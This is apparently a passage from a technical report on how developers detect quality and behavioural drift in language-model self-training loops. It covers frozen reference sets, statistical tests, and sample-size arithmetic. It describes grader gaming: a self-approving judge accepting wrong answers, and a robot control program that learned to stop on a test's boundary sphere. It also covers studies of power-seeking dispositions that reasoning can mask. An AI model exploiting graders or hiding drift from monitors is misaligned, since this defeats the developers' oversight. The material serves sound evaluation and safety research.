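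The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, down from 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Zhou then used a version of this judge to supply the reward, and had it solve each problem without seeing the model's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds, but the model's accuracy still did not improve.

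The experiment overstates how well this remedy works. Zhou held accuracy near 20% by suppressing the model's written reasoning, but the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems. A judge lacks that advantage when the problems are at the limit of the model's ability. In a coding test, committing to its own answer first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly less reliable, because most of its solutions were wrong. Suppressing the reasoning also exaggerates the problem, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou allowed reasoning, the models were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

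### How visible the failures are from inside the loop

A developer without outside measurements sees mainly the reward, and what it reveals depends on the grader.

| Grader | Reward during the failure | What exposes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite or answer key | falls if correctness falls, but can rise while variety is lost | variety among correct answers, and harder problems |
| Majority vote | jumps towards its maximum | a small labelled set, or identical answers to unrelated problems |
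| Agreement on ungated questions | rises towards its maximum | running the programs |
| The model's own judge | rises | true answers for a sample of outputs |

Drift is easiest to see when an external grader sets the reward, because a loss of correctness then lowers the reward. The developer only needs to average the reward over enough problems, provided the test measures the right thing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics loop that kept accepting changes that passed its tests but never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The test used a spherical boundary around the target, and the robot's control program learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

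Majority voting hides the loss of accuracy, but the jump in reward, the jump in KL divergence and the repeated final answer are all visible without labels. In the DAPO run, however, the two jumps came when accuracy was already collapsing, so they would have confirmed the failure but not warned of it.

The self-approving judge produces the fewest visible signs of drift. In the Qwen runs, the wrong answers it accepted were well formed and became shorter on average. Accuracy did not fall either, so an alarm for falling accuracy would not have gone off. The developer has to compare the judge's acceptance rate with true accuracy, which takes few labels. If accuracy is 20%, checking 50 answers by hand estimates it to within about 11 points, far less than the 74-point gap Zhou found.

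One run without drift is not enough to show that a method is safe. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs, which differed only in random seed, showed no inflation.

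## Frozen reference sets and distributional checks

When answers are graded within the training loop, scores can rise while the model gets no better. Developers can detect this with a frozen reference set. They can grade the model's answers to see whether it has become better or worse at particular tasks. They can also compare the whole distribution of its outputs with the starting model's to see how much the model has changed, including on prompts that have no right answer.

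### What goes into the set

Labelled tasks, which a program or an answer key can check, measure correctness. They should also cover skills that the training doesn't target, since a model trained by Sick and colleagues lost five points on a mathematics test outside its training topics. Human-written text measures how well the model predicts content from outside the training loop, including content it would rarely write itself.

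Open prompts, such as requests for advice or a short story, have no answer key, so the developer samples the starting model's answers before round 1 and stores them for comparison. To test for rare content, the developer uses prompts that only occasionally lead the starting model to an unusual solution method, dialect or fact. These prompts must not name the rare item, because a model that no longer produces it unprompted may still reproduce it when shown it, as happened with glasses in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment.

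Paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than the same number of separate questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about a model's self-interest and had another model paraphrase each one six ways. Correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so he treated only the questions as independent evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one, making the variance nine times as large.

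Storing full outputs as well as scores is also useful. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly designs training data for another model. When scores on two long-document benchmarks stalled, the agent re-examined the same outputs and found that 31% of the answers were too long. The cause was a mismatch in the format of the training data, and correcting it cut that share to 8% and raised both scores. Similarly, keeping the starting model's weights lets the developer test that model on any question added later.

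### What else has to stay fixed

A score also depends on the version of the grader, the decoding settings and the software that runs the model. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* freezes its evaluator and decoding settings at the start of a run and logs any change as a new configuration.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to one across a set of true-or-false questions. Its average accuracy is 67% at the ordinary temperature and 75% at zero. Zero temperature can also hide drift. If the model's chance of answering one of these questions correctly falls from 90% to 55%, it still answers correctly every time at zero temperature.

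For models that reason before answering, the reasoning setting matters even more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The rates at which the two models turned down extra resources or influence differed by 1 point with reasoning on and by 30 points with reasoning off. Evaluators should run the reference set for such a model in both settings.

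Serving software can also create differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large measured distances between instances of the same model and attributes them to different implementations of the inference software. The simplest way to avoid this is to run the starting model and the new one side by side on the same server, as Kaplan did for his main comparisons.

### Keeping the set out of the training data

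In a self-training loop, test questions can leak into the training data without anyone adding them. The model may have memorised a public benchmark before round 1 and then reproduce the benchmark's questions as new exercises.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* checks each new batch of training data against every evaluation benchmark in two ways. An n-gram check finds copies and near-copies by searching for runs of words that appear in both texts. An embedding check converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches for lists that are close together. If the model rewrites a question about a train as one about a lorry, the two versions share few long runs of words, but their embeddings may still be close.

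Neither check proves separation, because the thresholds are a matter of judgement. As a further test, a developer can later write new questions of the same type and difficulty. If scores rise on the old questions but not the new ones, leakage is a likely explanation.

### The starting model as the baseline

Suppose quality falls by 0.5 points every round, and the test detects a 2-point fall 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Comparing each model with the previous round's model measures a fall of only 0.5 points, whereas comparing it with the starting model measures the total loss, which reaches 2 points at round 4.

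| Round | Total loss | Chance of an alarm, compared with previous round | Chance of an alarm, compared with starting model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.0 points | 15% | 34% |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 15% | 80% |
| 8 | 4.0 points | 15% | over 99% |

The round-to-round check occasionally raises an alarm, but these alarms are hard to tell from false ones, and the check never improves. It is still useful for locating a sudden break.

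*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which balances false alarms against delay in detecting a change. The simplest version assumes one distribution before an unknown moment and another after it. A self-training loop fits this assumption poorly because the model changes every round, which is another reason to keep the baseline fixed.

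Once the loop has produced real gains, comparing the model only with the starting model can hide a later decline. If accuracy rises by 10 points up to round 4 and then falls by 3, the model still looks 7 points better than at the start. The developer also needs to save the round-4 model as a second fixed baseline, and to take into account that the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

### How many items the test needs

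When two models answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question. Each question contributes −1 if the new model fails where the old one passed, +1 if the reverse happens, and 0 otherwise. The number of questions needed is

n = (z_α + z_β)² v / δ²

where δ is the smallest fall worth detecting and v is the variance of those contributions. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses. For a one-sided test with 5% false alarms and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real fall of size δ), they are 1.645 and 0.842.

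Suppose 6% of questions go from pass to fail and 4% go from fail to pass. The pass rate falls by 2 points and v is about 0.1, so n is 6.18 × 0.1 / 0.0004, or about 1,550 questions. Detecting a 1-point fall would take four times as many. A two-sided test, which can also detect gains, would need about 1,960 questions for a 2-point change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, a 1947 method for paired pass/fail results that uses only the questions on which the models differ. The example has 1,550 questions, with 93 new failures and 62 new passes. The difference, 31, divided by the square root of the total, 155, is 2.5, which is above the 1.645 needed for an alarm.

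The assumed v of 0.1 may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many models and benchmarks and finds, as a rule of thumb, that v is roughly p(1 − p) with one answer per question, where p is the model's accuracy. At 50% accuracy, v would be 0.25, and detecting a 2-point fall would take about 3,900 questions. A developer can measure v directly in a pilot run.

Sampling several answers per question lowers v, because much of the noise comes from the model answering differently each time. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over several answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

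Sampling several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed, but not necessarily the computing time. If v is 0.1, and 0.08 of that comes from variation between answers to the same question, sampling four answers per question reduces v to 0.04. The test then needs about 620 questions and 2,480 answers, instead of 1,550 of each. This is worthwhile if labelled questions are scarce.

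### Comparing probabilities

Developers of a self-training loop have the model's weights, so they can compute KL divergence on frozen prompts without sampling new answers. For each of the starting model's stored answers, they compute its probability under the starting model and under the current model, then average the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

In the earlier example, the split between two openings moves from 50–50 to 90–10. Among 100 stored answers, the 50 with the favoured opening each contribute −0.85 bits and the other 50 each contribute 2.32 bits, for an average of 0.74 bits. Comparing in this direction reveals lost content but gives little information about new faults, since the starting model's stored answers may contain none of them.

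Perplexity on frozen human text works in a similar way but covers material that the starting model might never have written. Comparing the models document by document is best. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity rises by an average of 0.02 over 400 documents, and the change varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.005, so the test easily detects a 2% rise in perplexity. Results should also be split by subject, because a gain on common material can hide a loss on medical or legal text. A better average can also hide narrowing, as in Zhang's experiment with GPT-2.

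### Comparing samples

Some tests need only a model's outputs. The standard statistical approach is a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on images, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied them to language models.

The test that Gao and colleagues favour uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are independent answers from the old model, and y and y′ are independent answers from the new one, then

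MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E denotes an average. The value is zero if answers from different models are as similar, on average, as answers from the same model. Take the two openings again, with a kernel of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match 50% of the time, two new ones 82% of the time, and an old and a new one 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

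To judge whether a measured maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) could be due to chance, the developer pools the answers to each prompt, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the MMD. If fewer than 5% of these splits give an MMD at least as large as the measured one, the test flags drift.

Gao and colleagues compare longer answers using a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models with quantised (less precisely stored) weights or a hidden watermark in their outputs. Using continuations of Wikipedia text, it also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

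The kernel is crude, however. If an old model writes "hot tea" and "cold milk" equally often, and a new one writes "hot milk" and "cold tea" equally often, every position has the same mix of words and the MMD is zero. Conversely, if the new model begins every answer with "Sure", all the later words shift by one position and a trivial change looks large. Results also vary between studies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* used the test to detect quantisation in smaller models and found power below 20% and usually near 5%, which is barely better than chance at a 5% false-alarm rate.

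The developer can also train a classifier to tell the rounds apart, using half of the outputs for training and the rest for testing. If the rounds don't differ, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 200 test outputs, it would get at least 115 right by luck only about 2% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of drift.

With 100 samples, this method detected only 21% of the image changes that Rabanser and colleagues simulated. It detected 51% with 1,000 samples and 67% with 10,000. Its main advantage is that it shows which examples look most typical of the new distribution, so a person can read them and see what changed.

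### Counting rare items

The loss of rare content is one of the hardest changes for these tests to detect. Rabanser and colleagues simulated something similar by removing some or all of the images in one of ten categories. Even the method that performed best overall detected the removal 7% of the time with 200 samples and 70% of the time with 10,000.

Counting particular items is more direct but needs many samples. If the starting model produces an item once per 1,000 answers, 3,000 answers should contain about three examples. An unchanged model would still produce none about 5% of the time, so 3,000 is roughly the smallest sample in which finding none is significant at the 5% level. Detecting that the rate has halved would take about 20,000 answers. In a similar calculation for rare misbehaviour, Kaplan finds that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies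 from each model.

Pooling many rare items makes their loss much easier to detect. Suppose the developer lists 200 items, each with a rate of one in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 answers should contain about 126 of them at least once. If a quarter of the items have vanished, the expected number falls to 95, a gap of more than four standard deviations if the items occur independently. The developer can detect the loss from the pooled count, but can't tell from it which items are gone.

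Checking the probability the model assigns to a stored rare answer takes even less compute. The developer can see a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 without drawing any samples. This check covers only the exact wording stored, so the developer still needs to count sampled answers to notice whether the model now expresses the same idea differently.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Since 2024, much of the work on detecting changes in language models has been on commercial APIs, where customers can't see whether the provider has altered the model. The cost of repeated checks is a major concern there.

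In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in its reply. They repeat this ten times on each of two dates, average the values for each token and run a permutation test on the differences. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the output tokens. They look for short inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Near temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in its weights can break the tie.

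Five such inputs with three samples each are enough for a check. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same token three times on one input, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five.

The table shows results on collections of slightly altered models. The score is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The tied-input result comes from a larger set of models than the other three.

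| Test | Score | Yearly cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD on 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |

*DiFR* (2025) describes another efficient test, a rank-based one by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, it compares one new answer with about 100 from a reference model. If nothing has changed, the new answers' ranks should be spread evenly. The test would suit a frozen reference set because the developer could generate the reference answers once and reuse them every round.

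In a self-training loop, however, the developer already knows that the model has changed. A test that can detect a single step of fine-tuning will raise an alarm after every round, whether the model got better or worse. The most sensitive tests are therefore more useful for checking the evaluation tools, especially a grader that runs on another company's servers. If the grader changes between rounds, an unchanged model could appear to improve or decline. The log-probability study monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and inferred about two changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks.

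### Allowing some drift

For the trained model, it is more useful to test whether behaviour has changed by more than an acceptable amount. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test with an explicit tolerance. An automatic scorer rates both models' answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test then uses a small neural network to bet on how the two sets of scores will differ, starting with a wealth of 1. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however many prompts the developer tries.

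If each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.1, the wealth passes 20 after 32 prompts. A tolerance of ε divides every gain by exp(ε), so with ε = 0.05 it takes 67 prompts. In practice, some bets lose, and Richter and colleagues needed hundreds of prompts to detect the smaller changes in toxicity. The 5% guarantee covers one comparison between two models, so checking a new model every round still raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

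One suggestion is to base the test's tolerance on a change that the developer already considers harmless, such as different sampling settings. The test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that only one phrase triggers.

### Why an alarm doesn't show harm

The main objection to all distributional checks is that improvements also shift the distribution. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues measured how much adding worked examples to the prompt changed Llama 3's translations, and used that difference as the tolerance. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model that translates much better. The test correctly raised an alarm in nearly every run after 100 samples, but a developer who rejected the new model for that reason would have missed a large improvement.

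The size of the shift is only a rough guide to how much accuracy has changed. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama models on coding problems, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) explained 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both versions solved almost none of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

Measurements of a model's internal state have the same weakness. Kaplan tracked activations associated with power-seeking and found that training on correct medical advice shifted them, while harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. The model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on his questions about self-interest.

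A matched control, like the one Gupte and colleagues trained on real text, helps separate the effect of self-generated data from the effect of training in general. Prompts unrelated to the training data can also help. A loop that trains on code is more likely to change how the model writes programs than how it gives medical advice, so a large shift in the medical advice deserves attention. Some shift is normal even on unrelated prompts, as the Wikipedia result showed.

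The most direct remedy is to grade the outputs that changed most. Rabanser and colleagues took the examples that their classifier most confidently assigned to the new distribution and checked the image model's accuracy on them. They could tell harmful shifts from harmless ones by labeling only one example for every 100 to 1,000 sampled. For a language model, the developer could have a person or a test suite grade the 50 answers that look most typical of the latest round. This can reveal faults, but it overstates how common they are.

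### Saturation and a changing target

A frozen set becomes less informative as the model approaches a perfect score. Once saturated, it can't show further improvement, or losses on tasks harder than those it contains. It can still detect falls in the score, sometimes smaller ones than before, because answers vary less near the top. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but only shifts of 6.5 points or more at 85%.

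Replacing the set would restore headroom but break the comparison with earlier rounds. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* avoids this by using a fixed benchmark, called the anchor, alongside an active evaluation that changes. When progress stalls, the agent first analyses the existing results in more detail, then adds harder questions, and then related benchmarks. It chooses the hardest tier that a separate reference model solves between 20% and 60% of the time. The system runs both evaluations on each new model and never compares scores from different versions of the active one.

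The agent keeps a batch of training data if either score improves and the anchor score falls by no more than 0.5 points. Across eight anchors, each with its own training run, the average score reached 73.7, compared with 66.4 when the agent saw only the anchor. This is good evidence that a changing evaluation helps the agent find useful data, but less direct evidence about self-training, because an outside agent supplies the data and every round retrains from the same base model.

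The 0.5-point limit is about the size of the evaluation noise. Repeated passes over the same benchmark had standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, and most reported scores average three passes. At that noise level, the limit would reject about one in seven batches that had no effect on the anchor, and it would accept half of those that truly lowered it by 0.5 points. If the system measures each fall from the last accepted model, ten small losses could add up to 5 points without exceeding the limit. A second limit, measured from a fixed earlier model, would limit the total loss.

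The anchor is also used to choose which data and which model to keep, so its final score may be too optimistic. A developer who copies this design needs a third set of tasks, withheld from both the agent and the acceptance rule. This set can be added at any point in the loop because the starting model's weights are saved, so the old and new models can both be tested on it on the same day.

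## How much drift an unchanged model appears to show

Xu and colleagues measured how many problems an unchanged model seems to gain and lose between two evaluations, and Kaplan measured how much its behaviour seems to shift.

### A frozen control beside three rounds of training

Xu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the known answer, as in STaR. Another learned from solutions that agreed with a majority vote among its own samples. A third, included for comparison, learned from correct solutions written by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They evaluated a frozen copy of the starting model in the same way.

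With one answer per problem and random sampling turned off, this frozen copy produced the nine apparent losses and six apparent gains on 200 problems described at the start of the report. Answers can vary even without random sampling because a server processes many requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last decimal place of a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ. On one geometry problem, the frozen model's two solutions matched for 1,523 characters, diverged mid-sentence, and ended in 180 degrees (correct) and 120 degrees (wrong).

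Xu and colleagues checked this explanation by repeating the 200 problems. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 verdicts changed between runs, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time. So batching causes most of the false changes, but running requests one at a time doesn't remove them all, perhaps because the hosted service was also handling other customers' requests.

### From one answer to 128

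The replacement is to draw 128 answers per problem at an ordinary temperature and use the share that are correct, called the solve rate. A problem changes status only if its solve rate crosses a band around one half:

½ ± z√(1/(4k))

Here k is the number of answers and z is the width of the band in standard errors. The square root is the standard error of a solve rate of one half, where sampling noise is greatest. With k = 128 the standard error is 0.044, and with z = 2 the band runs from 0.41 to 0.59. A problem counts as solved once its rate reaches 0.59 and as unsolved once it falls below 0.41. It keeps its previous status in between, so a drop from 0.62 to 0.45 doesn't count as a loss. With only four answers per problem, the band would stretch from 0 to 1, and a solved problem could never become unsolved.

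On the same 200 problems, the frozen model now showed one loss and no gains. The two measures differed more on a set of 1,163 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because the starting model solved them roughly half the time. The result changed on 18.9% of these problems when judged by single answers, but on at most 0.8% when judged by solve rates.

Some false changes remain because problems have no earlier status at the first evaluation. Xu and colleagues count a problem as solved at the start if its rate is at least 0.5, so a problem that starts at 0.51 registers as a loss after falling only a little over 10 points.

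### Apparent new abilities

Accuracy can rise because a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. To look for new abilities, some researchers take the problems that the starting model never solved in k attempts and measure the share that the trained model solves at least once. They call this share the expansion rate.

A frozen model also has a nonzero expansion rate. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the frozen copy of the model failed 25 in all 128 attempts. When Xu and colleagues ran it again, it solved seven of those 25, an expansion rate of 0.280. The rate was 0.320 after training on correct answers, and 0.364, 0.167 and 0.192 in three runs of majority-vote training. None of these four rates is distinguishable from the frozen copy's.

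An unchanged model can appear to gain new abilities because zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't mean a zero chance of success. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. It will therefore appear to have gained the ability to solve about one in five such problems.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one brings the rate in that comparison to zero, because all seven false expansions were single lucky answers. But the 1% problem still has a 37% chance of producing two or more successes in its second set of attempts, so false expansions can still occur. Xu and colleagues could test the stricter rule more thoroughly because every training run had begun with a fresh evaluation of the same untrained model. These eleven evaluations form 110 before-and-after pairs. Across those pairs,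 the stricter rule gave an average rate of 0.058, slightly above the 0.048 measured after one version of majority-vote training. The average fell close to zero only when the rule required five correct answers, a threshold that would also discard real improvements.

Xu and colleagues succeeded by pooling the eleven evaluations, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem by the untrained model, and testing each problem separately against that pool with Fisher's exact test. If training changed nothing, a single success on a problem that the untrained model never solved is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,536 attempts made before and after training. The chance that it falls among the 128 attempts made after training is 8.3%, so one success is weak evidence of a change. The chance that two successes both fall there is 0.7%. Because there are 60 problems, Xu and colleagues added a correction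 that keeps the expected share of false detections at 5%.

The test detected no improvement when each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model was held out in turn and treated as an evaluation of the trained model. With only eleven cases, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

Few developers will have eleven evaluations of the starting model. With only four, the estimate for the two-answer rule could fall between 0.022 and 0.098, depending on which four they had. It took nine evaluations to pin the estimate down to within 0.02. Dedicated noise measurements cost a modest $340 out of the training study's total of $3,171.

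### What self-training gained and lost

Self-training still had clear effects after these corrections. The table shows the number of changes on the 1,163 medium-difficulty problems and the number of improvements on the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Model | Lost, of 1,163 | Gained, of 1,163 | Improved, of 22 rarely solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
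| Frozen control | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 106 | 149 | 2 |
| Trained on its own majority answers | 88 | 145 | 0–2 |
| Trained on the larger model's answers | not comparable | not comparable | 8–11 |

The control's figures are medians from sequences of four evaluations, to match the number of evaluations of the trained models. With only two evaluations, the control would have shown five losses, and the comparison would have made the trained models look worse than they were.

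The version trained on its own correct answers lost 106 problems while its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. In 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points, but 58 of the 106 losses and 60 of the 88 were larger than that. One problem asks for the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The starting model solved it 104 times out of 128, and the model trained on majority answers solved it 8 times. In the example Xu and colleagues print, the trained model still converts the number correctly to 11000111 but counts six ones instead of five. A majority vote in the next round would choose the wrong answer as the label.

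The problems behind these counts were chosen because their results could easily change in either direction, so the counts don't measure how much a model forgets in ordinary use. On the 200 more typical problems, one or two went from solved to unsolved after self-training, compared with one for the control.

The results on rarely solved problems support the idea that self-training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the majority vote, which improved only one of these 22 problems, although the model had collapsed into repetition by then and many answers were cut off. Training on the larger model's answers also had a bigger advantage on these problems than its greater overall gain would predict. But the comparison on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved is too small to be conclusive. Across three runs, training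 on the larger model's answers improved five of them and majority-vote training improved two. Three rounds of training on problems much easier than AIME also can't show that self-training never produces new abilities.

### Errors that a frozen control misses

Because a frozen control gets no training, it can't show how much results vary by chance between training runs. Xu and colleagues repeated the majority-vote training with different random seeds and scored every run on the same 175 problems. The first run lost 11 problems and gained 20, the second lost 29 and gained 19, and the third lost 24 and gained 18. A developer who did only one of the first two runs would have judged the method beneficial or harmful depending on the seed.

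The control also can't reveal a fault that appears only when the model's style changes. The version trained on the larger model's solutions became similarly long-winded, and after one round the share of its answers cut off by the length limit on the medium-difficulty problems rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The grader marked unfinished answers wrong, which made this version look like the most destructive of all, with 177 losses. Among answers that did finish, accuracy rose from 66% to 85%. That increase overstates the improvement, since answers to easier problems are more likely to finish, but the loss count is clearly not a reliable measure of the damage. Logging the share of cut-off answers in every round would reveal the problem with no extra effort.

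### Kaplan's instrument for changes in behaviour

Behaviour is harder to score than mathematics. Xu and colleagues tested the same stored models three times on 50 harmful requests. After majority-vote training, the refusal rate appeared to change by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the second change was statistically significant, and it would have looked like a safety failure if that had been the only run.

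Kaplan designed a test for this kind of measurement and applied it to Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. A third model classified the replies, for example by whether the tested model turned down extra resources it didn't need. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately by fine-tuning on harmful medical advice rather than through self-training, so his results show how well the test measures a shift of known origin, but not how often self-training causes drift.

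The first part is a null test, in which every model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on the questions about self-interest. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

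To find where the noise came from, Kaplan had the classifier score the same replies again, which measured its inconsistency, and subtracted that from the variation between two sets of answers by the same model. In six comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences in how much training changed the answers to each question. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than making the classifier more consistent would. This applies only to random errors, since a mistake the classifier makes every time adds no noise.

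Another control tests the software. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sped up a model by having a smaller draft model propose tokens, which the full model then accepted or replaced. This method mathematically preserves the output distribution, so a measured difference would point to a fault in the code. The control exposed two such faults during development. A developer could create a similar control for a self-training loop by running the training code with a learning rate of zero and evaluating the model it saves.

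When a test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large the drift could still be. He takes the 90% confidence interval and finds the smallest range centred on zero that contains it. For one fine-tuned model, the estimated drift was −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. For another, it was −4.7 with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2. Neither result was significant at the 5% level, but only the first is good evidence that little had changed. Even that bound may be too low, because Kaplan ran the two models on different server instances, which can shift results by up to about 3 points.

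### A shift hidden by reasoning

Kaplan varied the harmful share of 6,000 training examples to see how the test's results change with the strength of the drift. In the comparison described earlier, that share was three quarters. The table shows the difference, in points, between how often Qwen turned down extra resources or influence and how often a copy trained only on correct advice did.

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
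|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until harmful examples made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew with the share of harmful examples. The 2.9-point bound above is sound for the 75% model with reasoning on, but very misleading if applied to the model in general.

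Very little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, because fewer than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

One explanation Kaplan considers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. If so, self-training on written reasoning might change answers both with and without reasoning, and reasoning would hide less of the change. Nobody has tested this.

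### Whether a judge's bias cancels out

Kaplan also argues that the judge in a drift test doesn't have to be more capable than the model or even unbiased, which would be convenient for developers. The test only needs to compare two versions of a model, so on this argument the judge's biases affect both scores equally and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

He cites the null test as direct evidence, but it can't support the argument. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so their expected difference is zero "for any judge, however biased", as he explains in his earlier paper. Even a judge that approved every answer would pass. The argument has to hold when the answers change, and in that case it is only partly right.

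Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model is right 40% of the time, the judge approves 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% of its answers. If accuracy rises to 50%, the judge approves 60%, so a real gain of 10 points is measured as 6. As long as the judge's error rates stay constant, the measured change equals the true change times the difference between the two approval rates, here 0.6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this difference, known as Youden's J, to check whether a judge is good enough to rely on.

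Even in this favourable case, the bias isn't constant. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same error rates to show that a judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. This judge adds 14 points to a model that is right 40% of the time and takes 6 points from one that is right 90% of the time. The comparison still shows the right direction of drift but understates its size. If the other sources of noise stay the same, detecting the drift takes about 2.8 times as many questions as with a perfect judge.

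### When the bias doesn't cancel

The direction can be wrong too if the judge makes different mistakes on the new model's answers. Suppose accuracy stays at 40%, but the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge approves 50% of them instead of 30%. Its approval rate rises 12 points, from 54% to 66%, even though accuracy hasn't improved. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this as judge drift, in which a fixed judge agrees less with human evaluators because the cases have changed.

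*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact rule for the error in comparing two sets of answers. The scorer's error on each set is the share of answers it wrongly flags minus the share it wrongly misses, and the error in the comparison is the difference between those two errors. In Crayton's experiment, models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample. Yet the measured difference between a neutral follow-up prompt and one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge was 9.3 points with the scorer and 2.3 with the reference rater. The reference rater was itself a language model, so its figure isn't necessarily the right one.

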